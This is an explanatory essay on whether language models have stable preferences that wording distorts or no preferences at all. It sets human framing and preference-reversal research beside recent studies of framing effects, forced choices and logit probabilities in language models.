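# Do language models have preferences that wording distorts, or no preferences at all?

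## What is the disagreement about?

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often reverse a choice between two options when the same options are worded differently. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this too. Their choices can also change when someone reorders the answers or asks the question in the middle of a different task. Researchers disagree about why. Some think a model has fairly stable preferences, but that shortcuts learned from human writing distort them. Others think a model has no lasting preferences, and that the wording itself produces the answer.

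### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and Program B, which offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Another 155 students read the same story but chose between Program C, under which "400 people will die", and Program D, which carried a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

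If 600 people are at risk and 200 survive, then 400 die, so A and C are the same program under two descriptions. So are B and D. The gamble saves 200 people on average, as many as the certain program. A student can reasonably take the certain program to avoid gambling with lives, or gamble for a chance of saving everybody, but neither is a reason to switch when "saved" becomes "die". Yet 72% chose the certain program when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the answer for at least half of the students.

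David Mandel disputes that the two descriptions match. He suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes the certain program sound better in the first version and worse in the second. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the wordings shrank from 32 points to 16, though his sample was too small to rule out chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, reran his procedure with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly" included.

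The basic result has also been replicated, with a smaller effect. The Many Labs project of 2014 repeated the disease problem in 36 laboratories with more than 6,000 people, according to *Framing Effect*, a page by FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications. FORRT's entry on the 1981 article gives the project's effect size as d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The original percentages imply roughly twice that.

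Language models show gaps of a similar size. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four risk scenarios. Before reading extra information about the options, the models chose the safe one 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording.

### How a model produces a choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token accordingly. To get a choice out of this machinery, researchers often use a forced choice: they tell the model to reply with "A" or "B" only, so that a single token is the whole answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate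 Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the probability of token i after prompt x as

P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ)

Here u_i(x) is the logit and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. At a given temperature, the relative odds of A and B depend only on the gap between their logits. If the model puts all its probability on those two tokens and A's logit is one point higher, it answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. Near zero, it almost always picks the token with the higher logit.

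We therefore learn little from one answer. At a temperature of 1, the model in this example gives the lower-scoring answer about once in four tries. At temperature zero, the answers stop varying, but they also stop showing how close the scores were, because the model picks the higher-scoring answer whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. In the film comparisons in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models repeated their own answers 96% to 100% of the time at temperature zero, and the few inconsistencies clustered where the two options were nearly tied. This kind of consistency means only that the same text leads to the same output, as it does in most software.

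Forced-choice tests, which accept only A or B, also record an apparent preference when a model would otherwise have answered "equal preference" or "depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models give those answers, and they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Buchanan and Foster also prove that softmax is mathematically equivalent to a random utility model, the standard economic account in which each option has a fixed value, chance adds some noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. The equivalence holds for any scores, including those of an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the logits are the model's values. It applies only to a single prompt. Whether the scores for the same two options keep their order when the prompt changes is a separate empirical question, which Buchanan and Foster test. Most of the disagreement is about how the gap between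 two logits changes with the prompt.

### What counts as the same choice

A *preference* here is a ranking of outcomes that guides a chooser's decisions and stays the same when the options are described differently. Usage differs between fields, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. A *format effect* is a change in choice caused by features with no meaning, such as the order of the answers, their labels, or a yes/no form.

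Format effects look especially damaging to any claim that models have preferences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tests how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options. Its tests include relabelling the answers from a/b to x/y and listing them in the opposite order. By the paper's standard, a model whose choice flips under such changes is "responding to surface form".

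Some changes of answer fall under none of these headings because the question itself has changed. In the film study, four large models ranked films in much the same order across several ways of asking which was better, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.88 (1 means an identical order). When the prompt asked for a recommendation to a general audience, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about 0.3. A human critic with very firm tastes would show a similar drop, because the films people love differ from the ones they recommend to strangers.

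### The two readings

The heuristics reading starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information use shortcuts to choose sensibly. One such shortcut is treating losses as more serious than equal gains. Human writing reflects both people's values and their shortcuts, so a model trained on it may acquire both. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) applied an early version of this idea, using known human biases to guess where Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would go wrong. In a test inspired by framing effects, Jones and Steinhardt put an irrelevant function before each programming problem. Codex's rate of correct solutions fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on what the function contained, and Codex often copied the irrelevant line. The drop is clearly a distortion because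 a programming problem has a right answer, but the choice between programs A and B has none, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy.

Better support comes from Buchanan and Foster's investment experiment, in which twelve models chose between assets with different returns and risks. The models almost always rejected an asset that was worse on both counts, and they ranked assets consistently. Moving an asset to another position on the list, or adding a clearly inferior third one, changed how strongly a model favoured one asset over another, but reversed the order only where the model was close to indifferent. In the disease problem, the two programs save the same number of people on average, so anyone who mainly counts expected lives is also nearly indifferent, and a small effect of wording is enough to flip the choice. A flip in such a case is weak evidence that the chooser has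 no preferences in other cases.

On the no-preference view, wording has nothing to distort, because nobody can point to a neutral version of the disease problem that reveals a model's real choice. The model computes its logits anew for each prompt. Pretraining rewards it for predicting text by millions of writers with opposing tastes, which gives no obvious reason for a single ranking to emerge. Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), an essay by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, states this view bluntly. Mastykarz writes that a model asked in an empty chat which web framework to use will probably name React, which dominates its training data, but will name Svelte if asked inside a project full of Svelte files.

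The essay reports no experiment, and its example is weaker than it looks. Switching frameworks halfway through a project takes a lot of work, so a human engineer who loves React would also choose Svelte in the middle of a Svelte project. A stable preference can produce different answers when the options have different outcomes. Format effects are better evidence for the essay's view, since a shortcut about losses gives no reason to change an answer when two labels are swapped. In *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues take a more moderate position. They criticize earlier tests of stability for varying only incidental things such as syntax and option order, and they treat a measured preference as relative to the surrounding task.

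The disagreement affects whether researchers can learn what a model prefers by averaging its answers over many wordings of a question. If wording distorts a real ranking, averaging should cancel much of the distortion and leave something close to that ranking. If there is no ranking, the average reflects only the wordings the researcher chose, and another researcher who chose different ones could find the opposite.

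Other positions lie between these two. Psychologists have long argued over whether people retrieve preferences or construct them on the spot, and *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes this dispute for consumers. The results in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggest that a model might hold several rankings, with context or chance determining which one it uses.

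### Three imaginary choosers

Suppose three choosers face the disease problem. Each has a score gap between the certain program and the gamble, and chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1.

The Ranker has a fixed ranking plus noise. It scores a certain outcome 1 point higher than a gamble with the same average result, whatever the wording. The Flincher has the same ranking, plus a shortcut about losses that lowers this gap by 2.2, from 1 to −1.2, whenever the word "die" appears. It chooses the certain program 73% of the time under gain wording and 23% under loss wording, very close to the rates among Tversky and Kahneman's students. The Echo has no ranking. Its scores come from the associations of the words in the prompt, which here happen to produce the same gaps of 1 for "saved" and −1.2 for "die".

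On the original experiment the Flincher and the Echo are identical. Other tests can pull them apart.

| Test | Ranker | Flincher | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question exactly | Certain program 73% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| Swap the positions of the answers | 73% | 73% | Could be anything; may favour whichever comes first |
| Change "saved" to "die" | 73% | 23% | 23% here, but no rule fixes the size or direction |
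| Make the certain program plainly better | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% in both wordings | High only if the text makes it the likely answer |
| Ask about a new topic | Favours certainty by the same margin | Same margin, same drop under loss wording | Earlier answers give no guide |

Repeating the question is the easiest test, but it can't distinguish the Echo from the Flincher, because the Echo is perfectly steady as long as the text stays the same. The test with a plainly better option works because a large difference in value outweighs the Flincher's shortcut. If the certain program saved 400 people, raising the gap to 6, the shortcut would reduce the gap only to 3.8, and the Flincher would still choose the better program about 98% of the time.

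The word "plainly" matters in that row because a chooser with real preferences can fail this test when the comparison takes some arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave 86 people a choice between a 25% chance to win $240 with a 75% chance to lose $760, and a 25% chance to win $250 with a 75% chance to lose $750. All 86 took the second. When the researchers split the same gambles into two separate decisions, 73% of another group picked the combination that adds up to the first, worse gamble. So a failure is evidence against real preferences only if the better option was easy to see.

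Real models are not Rankers. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that switching between gain and loss descriptions of the same probability changed the advice of seven models by more than the ordinary variation between repeated answers, so noise alone cannot explain the change. Telling a Flincher from an Echo is much harder, and no single row is enough to do it. An Echo trained on enough human writing will have picked up human caution about losses on many topics, along with the human habit of taking the better deal, so it may pass the last two tests by imitation. A Flincher might have a second shortcut that favours the first answer on a list, in which case it would fail the swap.

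### Strong and weak preferences

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher quoted by Lydia Nottingham in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, places preferences on a spectrum from strong to weak. Strong preferences "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing". Weak ones are statistical tendencies that appear in the average over many trials "but flip under different conditions".

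This describes the behaviour but not its cause. In the disease problem, the Flincher's and the Echo's choices are both weak preferences, since one word flips them, but only the Flincher has a fixed ranking underneath. The word "reasonable" matters because, as the film recommendations showed, a preference should survive a new description of the same options but can't be expected to survive a different question.

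Nottingham spent about a year trying to extract utility functions (numerical values for every outcome) from language models, and concludes that such functions are not a helpful way to think about the models. She would rather describe a model by the probabilities with which it moves from one state to the next. One of her arguments is that a model's output is random even when everything else stays fixed. This argument is weak, since the Ranker is also random and still has a ranking. Her stronger argument is that a model's apparent preferences depend closely on the exact prompt and the preceding context, which does count against a stable ranking.

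Paleka does not seem to regard weak preferences as no preferences. He co-wrote *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors begin the abstract by granting that models can be said to have preferences, because they reliably pick certain tasks over others. They add that a model can adopt different personas, the characters it speaks as, whose preferences differ radically.

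## Do people have stable preferences beneath their framing effects?

The heuristics reading is based on a view of people in which mental shortcuts distort a fairly stable ranking of outcomes. Psychologists and economists have debated this view for more than fifty years, and it fits some human choices much better than others.

### Bounded rationality and the hidden ranking

Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s, when he attacked the assumption that people always pick the best available option. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) summarizes his view as one in which people look for an option that is good enough. Someone looking for a flat might set a maximum rent and a maximum commute, then take the first flat that meets both. They never rank all the flats in the city, and could end up with a different one if they saw them in a different order. So bounded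 rationality requires only a few standards, not a stable ranking beneath the shortcuts.

The idea of a hidden ranking comes from later work in economics. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In one proposal they discuss, a doctor must treat an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to a survey about medical gambles. The doctor fits a model to the answers that includes two distortions, an exaggerated fear of losses and a skewed sense of probability, then removes both and uses what is left to pick the treatment. Researchers who average a language model's answers over many wordings hope to remove the effects of wording in a similar way.

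Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. They use an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from the experiment which price is distorted.

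They also imagine Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake when it is in a prominent place on a cafeteria counter. Suppose Joe acquires Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The position of the cake might still matter to him, because he made no error of reasoning when he noticed the cake and wanted it.

Infante and colleagues accept that the objection has limits. A household that pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake, since everyone agrees that a lower price is better. Defenders of the economists' approach have replied that it can do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends it by appeal to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's preferences fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This may be enough for a policymaker who needs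 a consistent standard of what is good for Joe. It helps the heuristics reading less, because that reading needs a ranking that guides the chooser's decisions, and a ranking that an outsider makes consistent afterwards doesn't guide them.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents. In one pair, the first bet had an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The second had a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, since (11 × 12 − 24)/12 = 9 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5)/12 = 9.

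About half the gamblers chose each bet. But when they had to state the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 88% asked more for the long shot. Of those who had chosen the likely win, 87% still put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

People who stick to such answers can lose money without ever gambling. Suppose a man will buy or sell the long shot at $4 and the likely win at $2, but prefers the likely win when choosing between them. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $4, swaps it for the likely win, and buys that back for $2. He has lost $2 and holds neither bet, so the experimenter can repeat the process.

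The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people behave strangely around psychologists, and designed experiments to avoid them, but the reversals persisted.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found the source of the inconsistency by adding a third option, a fixed sum of cash between a person's two stated prices. If someone prices the long shot at $4 but would rather have $3 in cash, their price is too high, judged by their own choices. Between 40% and 50% of answers showed a reversal. In 90% of those, the choices were consistent with one another but conflicted with the prices. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so asking for one draws attention to the money a bet could pay. When he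 and his colleagues replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Slovic warns against defending stable preferences by saying that choices reveal the real ranking and prices distort it, because calling the long shot "overpriced" assumes that choice is the correct measure. In another study, people compared two road safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, at least for important, complex or unfamiliar options such as jobs, houses and surgery.

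### Arbitrary starting points, orderly answers

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) offers an explanation of how people could construct their preferences on the spot and still behave in orderly ways. In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which one they wanted more without knowing how much they wanted either.

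In most of the later experiments, people heard an unpleasant noise, considered a hypothetical offer containing an arbitrary number, and then stated how much money they would need to listen to the noise again.

| Participants | What they valued | Arbitrary number | Average after a low number | Average after a high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 people at MIT | Noise lasting 10 to 60 seconds | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
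| 90 MIT students | Noise lasting 100 to 600 seconds | Three digits of their Social Security number, as dollars and cents | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 53 MIT students, bidding in groups | 60 seconds of noise | 10¢ or $1 | 67¢ | $2.11 |
| 59 people at Berkeley | A drink of vinegar and Gatorade, measured in seconds of noise | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

Within each group the answers made sense. In the first noise experiment, people asked for about 28¢ to hear 10 seconds of the noise, 49¢ for 30 seconds and 66¢ for 60 seconds, and the ratios between the prices were about the same whichever number they started from. An economist who saw only one group would have concluded that its members knew how much avoiding the noise was worth to them.

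Ariely and colleagues explain the order with an example about wine. A woman would accept paying anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone asks if she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, and for whatever reason she agrees. To be consistent, she then has to value both bottles at $25 or more, and the rare one above the ordinary one. The level of her prices is an accident of her first answer, but they are ordered because she remembers that answer and can easily compare the bottles.

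In one experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each after seeing a different hypothetical payment. One group saw the payments in the order 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ and the other in reverse. For the third noise, the group that started at 10¢ asked for 45¢ and the group that started at 90¢ asked for 63¢, although both had by then seen the same three numbers. The first number therefore had the strongest influence, even though it belonged to a different noise. If the students had taken the numbers as information about what the noises were worth, the order should have made no difference. If the latest number had the strongest influence, the group that had just seen 90¢ should have asked for more.

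People may know how much they dislike a noise and simply struggle to put a dollar value on it. The Social Security experiment offers some support for this. Its students also ranked the noise among nuisances such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and their digits had no detectable effect on where they put it. The experiment with the vinegar drink is harder to explain this way because the answers did not involve money. Given a choice between the drink and two minutes of noise, a typical person in the one-minute group would have taken the drink, while a typical person in the three-minute group would have taken the noise, even though both groups had just sampled the two. The groups therefore differed in how they ranked the two outcomes, though with only 59 participants the size of the difference is uncertain.

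The wine example also matters for testing language models. A person who remembers every earlier choice and wants to be consistent can satisfy the rules of rational choice from any starting point. A model that answers many questions in one conversation could do the same, because its earlier answers are part of the text it processes. If a researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, the model has no earlier answers to match, so any consistency has to come from its training. Consistent answers across separate conversations are therefore better evidence of stable preferences, though they could still reflect fixed associations between words.

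### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers have no opinion behind them. He found that on several political issues, a person's answers at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe many of these answers as essentially random. Researchers call them non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

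A non-attitude differs from a constructed preference. The woman with the wine does come to want it at a certain price, even if an accident settled that price, while a respondent with a non-attitude never wants anything in particular. We can't tell the two apart from one answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. They suggest looking at whether the question gives anyone a reason to prefer one answer. A person whose ratings of a routine greeting vary wildly probably has no preference about it. But if the ratings of an AI's neutral reply on a contested topic vary, the person may be weighing real considerations differently each time.

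Ghafouri and colleagues study the people whose judgments help train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they favour. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The heuristics reading may therefore overstate how much of what models learn from people reflects stable values and familiar shortcuts, since the training data also contain answers from people who had no view.

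### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals, later argued that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, with feedback and real stakes. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar experiment are poor evidence of what they want.

Some results fit the view that people have stable preferences beneath framing effects. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. But becoming consistent doesn't prove that people discovered preferences they already had. People who lose money whenever they contradict themselves will learn to be consistent, and they can do so from any starting point, including a valuation influenced by their Social Security number.

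A better test is to start people from different numbers and see whether practice brings their answers together. In the first noise experiment in the table, the group that started from 50¢ still asked for more after nine rounds than the group that started from 10¢. The gap was wider in the auctions. Bids within each small market moved closer together over the rounds, but towards that market's own arbitrary level, and the average payment for a noise was 59¢ in markets with the high starting number and 8¢ in markets with the low one.

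Nine rounds in about 25 minutes is still very little practice. Plott may well be right about coffee, which people buy for decades. According to Hoeffler and Ariely, most researchers take the middle view that people construct preferences for things that are new to them. The disease problem is new to almost everyone who reads it.

### When two wordings carry different information

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, question the assumption made so far that responding to wording is some kind of fault. They point out that a listener can learn different things from two descriptions with the same literal meaning by considering why the speaker chose one of them. They call the descriptions information-equivalent only when that choice gives no clue that matters to the decision, and they argue that responding to the difference is irrational only in that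 case.

Shoppers like minced beef better when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a listener could infer from "75% lean" that beef is usually less lean than this, and from "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty. A shopper who prefers the "75% lean" package is using real but inconclusive evidence.

Leong (2017) also considers less flattering explanations of the same behaviour. The word "lean" may simply bring pleasant things to mind, or it may lead people to think of the beef's good points first and so come up with more of them. On either explanation, the effect has nothing to do with the beef. Telling shoppers that a coin toss had decided the label could separate these explanations from Sher and McKenzie's. Shoppers could then infer nothing about the seller from the label, but the pleasant associations would remain.

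In the disease problem, a student might take "400 people will die" as a sign that the experts think poorly of that program. Mandel instead thought that the two versions differed in literal meaning. Inferences like the student's can't explain everything, though. The students who turned their own Social Security numbers into prices knew that the numbers contained no information about the noise, but the numbers still affected their answers.

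Sher and McKenzie's argument applies fairly well to models. Models learn from the writing of people who often choose their words for a reason, so a model that treats "lean" as a hint about the beef has learned something true. Framing tests rarely tell the model that the wording was chosen at random. Some of the shift in a model's answers between "saved" and "die" may therefore be a sensible inference, a possibility missing from both readings of the disagreement.

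### How large are the human effects, and how stable are people?

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the Many Labs replication project, found a smaller effect for the disease problem than the original study did. If people are evenly split overall, its d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two wordings. So wording decided the answer for at least a quarter of the participants, and possibly for many more, but up to three-quarters might have given the same answer either way. The gap in the original study was 50 points, so at most half of its participants could have done so.

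Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, found a framing effect of only about 5 points, too small to rule out chance. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to choose between two ways of loosening their state's COVID restrictions, using the numbers from the original problem. He thought a real pandemic might make people consider the choice more carefully, but the effect was larger, about 20 points, among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID. There were too few of them for a firm result. He also collected eleven other estimates from the same year. All were smaller than the original effect, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure.

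Even a very precise estimate of the framing effect in the disease problem would not show how strongly people respond to framing in general. Monin and Oppenheimer urge researchers to use several versions of a story, since the size of an effect can vary from one to the next (*The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*). Comparing a model with people on a single problem has the same limitation.

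Framing studies usually ask each person once, so they can't show whether a person's preferences stay the same over time. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined long-running surveys covering 358 measures of risk-taking and 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.60 for self-reported frequency of risky behaviour. It was 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choices between gambles, which means about three-quarters of the differences between people on a typical task were random error.

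The tasks may explain some of this. If most people have similar attitudes to small gambles, reliability is low even when each person is fairly steady, because there are few real differences between people to detect. But the measures also agreed poorly with one another. Pedroni (2017) reports a similar disagreement between methods of measuring risk preference, and suggests that people may construct the preference during measurement.

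Other researchers have found more stability. A press release from Universität Basel describes a study of more than 1,500 people, whose general willingness to take risks varied from person to person but stayed stable over time, much as intelligence scores do. The two sets of findings are compatible, because combining many noisy measures can reveal a tendency that no single measure shows clearly. But a general tendency to take risks doesn't determine what a person will do in a particular case. It is closer to what Paleka calls a weak preference.

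Reliability also varied a great deal by topic. It was 0.91 for how often people smoke and 0.18 for how often they take ethical risks. At least in surveys, people are very steady in some parts of life and close to random in others.

### Holding models to the same standard

If a model has no preferences because it chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on another, or because its choice between two medical programs changes with the wording, then the gamblers in Las Vegas have no preferences either. Ariely and colleagues partly accept this conclusion. They think people's choices can be orderly within narrow circumstances without revealing any underlying preference. A defender of the no-preference reading can agree, but then a lack of preferences no longer distinguishes models from people. Unstable answers alone can't establish that difference.

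Comparing models with people doesn't support the heuristics reading either. A person who switches programs when the wording changes from "saved" to "die" may have had no stable ranking of them for a shortcut to distort, so the same switch in a model doesn't show that it has one.

More useful evidence would come from choices that people nearly always make the same way. Almost all the business students valued the keyboard more than the trackball, whatever their Social Security numbers. If a model gave inconsistent answers to comparisons as easy as that, or changed its answer when someone relabelled the options, it would be unstable on choices where people are consistent.

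People and language models also differ in memory. In Ariely and colleagues' account, an arbitrary first answer turns into something like a preference because the person remembers it and sticks to it. A language model can do this within a conversation, but a preference it constructs there is lost when a new conversation begins, unless the software supplies a record of the first answer. A person who settled on $25 for the wine may still be paying that next year.

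## Do models respond to the wording of a choice as people do?

Many people reverse their choice in the disease problem when the outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved, whether or not they had a stable ranking of the options. On the heuristics reading, models do something similar because they learned the habit from human writing. This is partly plausible, since a model can learn a habit from text without sharing the feeling that produced it.

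### Learning the shortcut without the feeling

Psychologists often explain framing effects by loss aversion, the tendency to be more affected by a loss than by an equal gain. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) assumed that a language model can't be averse to losses, which suggested that it might show no framing effects. But they also described how a model could show them anyway. People, including doctors, prefer a drug with 98% survival to one with 2% mortality, although the two figures are equivalent. If phrases about mortality regularly make people wary, they will tend to write wary words after those phrases. A model that learns to predict the text will learn the connection, even though it lacks the feeling that created it.

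Suri and colleagues put similar questions to people and to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and gave the model a new chat for every trial. Both judged an item more effective when its features were described positively. The researchers suggest that language itself may cause some of the framing effect in people too. The result is weak evidence for that, because the model learned from text written by people whose feelings respond to such wording.

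In an earlier test, Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, choices modelled on the disease problem, with varying chances of rescue. They reported that its answers also shifted predictably with the framing.

Learning from text explains how a model might get the shortcut, but not how it would get a stable ranking for the shortcut to distort. The Echo, the imaginary chooser with no ranking, could learn the same connection between "mortality" and caution. It is more useful to test whether a model reacts to loss wording the same way across many different problems, as the Flincher would.

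Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, came closer to such a test. They gave 20 models pairs of questions about 200 management decisions, covering 30 biases known from people. The questions in each pair differed almost only in the element meant to trigger the bias. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with positive scores meaning that the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. In the simplest version of the score, a model that answered 5 on a seven-point scale to one question and 3 to the other would get (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4.

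The average score for the framing effect was 0.41, compared with 0.01 for a program that answered at random, and nearly every model scored between 0.29 and 0.53. So the shift carried over to new situations. But on average the models strongly reversed two of the 30 biases, status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (investors' habit of selling winners and keeping losers). In both cases the models preferred change. If models simply absorbed human shortcuts from human writing, we would expect them to show these two biases as well.

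### Steady choices, moving probabilities

A model's answers can stay the same while the probabilities behind them change. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, measured both in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes quick decisions for other software and writes no text. Jev gives each listed option a probability and chooses the most probable one.

The researchers collected 2,000 responses to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. They used the original problem and an edited version, and worded each in terms of both gains and losses.

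| Version | Wording | Chose the certain option | Probability of the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gain | 100% | about 95% |
| Original | Loss | 97% | about 60% |
| Edited | Gain | 100% | about 69% |
| Edited | Loss | 100% | about 79% |

The last column is calculated from the confidence scores that Jev returned. With two options, confidence is twice the higher probability minus one, so a confidence of 90% means the more probable option has a probability of 95%.

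Jev's choices barely change with the wording, whereas loss wording cut the share of Tversky and Kahneman's students choosing the certain program by 50 points. But in the original problem, loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points on average. In terms of scores, the certain program's lead over the gamble fell from about 3 to about 0.4. That drop is slightly larger than the 2.2 that made the Flincher switch programs, but Jev kept its choice because it started with a bigger lead.

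In the edited problem, loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, the opposite of its effect in the original. The original result is therefore not good evidence for the heuristics reading, because a general shortcut about losses should push the same way in both versions. With only two problems, we can't tell which result is typical, or whether the editing changed something else that mattered.

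Another shortcut, the sunk-cost fallacy, carried over better to the edited version. People often continue an unattractive project because they have already spent money on it. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether to invest in such a project, with and without past spending. Jev always refused, but past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version, and from 0% to about 9% in the edited one.

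TypeSafe trains Jev's probabilities to match outcomes, so that answers with a probability of 60% should be right about 60% of the time. Neither program in the disease problem is the right answer, so it is unclear what the probabilities measure in such a choice, and 60% may not mean a mild preference. The shifts in probability can still matter in practice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of customer-service software that handles a request automatically when the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, although the model's choice stays the same.

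### A vote in which the wording may matter for good reason

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger shift in the choices themselves. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine being a person voting between options A and B. People who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if too few others choose it. Each model answered each of two wordings 20 times, with no contact between the copies.

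The *personal wording* starts with what happens to the reader: "If you choose option A, you will survive." The *majority wording* describes what happens when most people choose A and when most choose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the personal wording and 68.8% under the majority wording. Wang and Zhang conclude that framing can dominate a choice even when the incentives are identical.

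Whether the incentives are identical takes some checking.

| Result of the vote | Personal wording | Majority wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most choose A | A-voters live, B-voters die (both explicit) | B-voters die (explicit), A-voters live (implied) |
| Most choose B | A-voters live (explicit), B-voters live (implied) | Everyone lives (explicit) |
| Exact tie | A-voters live (explicit), B-voters live (implied) | No outcome given |

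The missing outcome for a tie hardly matters in a vote among billions of people. Apart from ties, a careful reader would work out the same consequences from both texts, though the majority wording makes it much easier to miss that A is safe.

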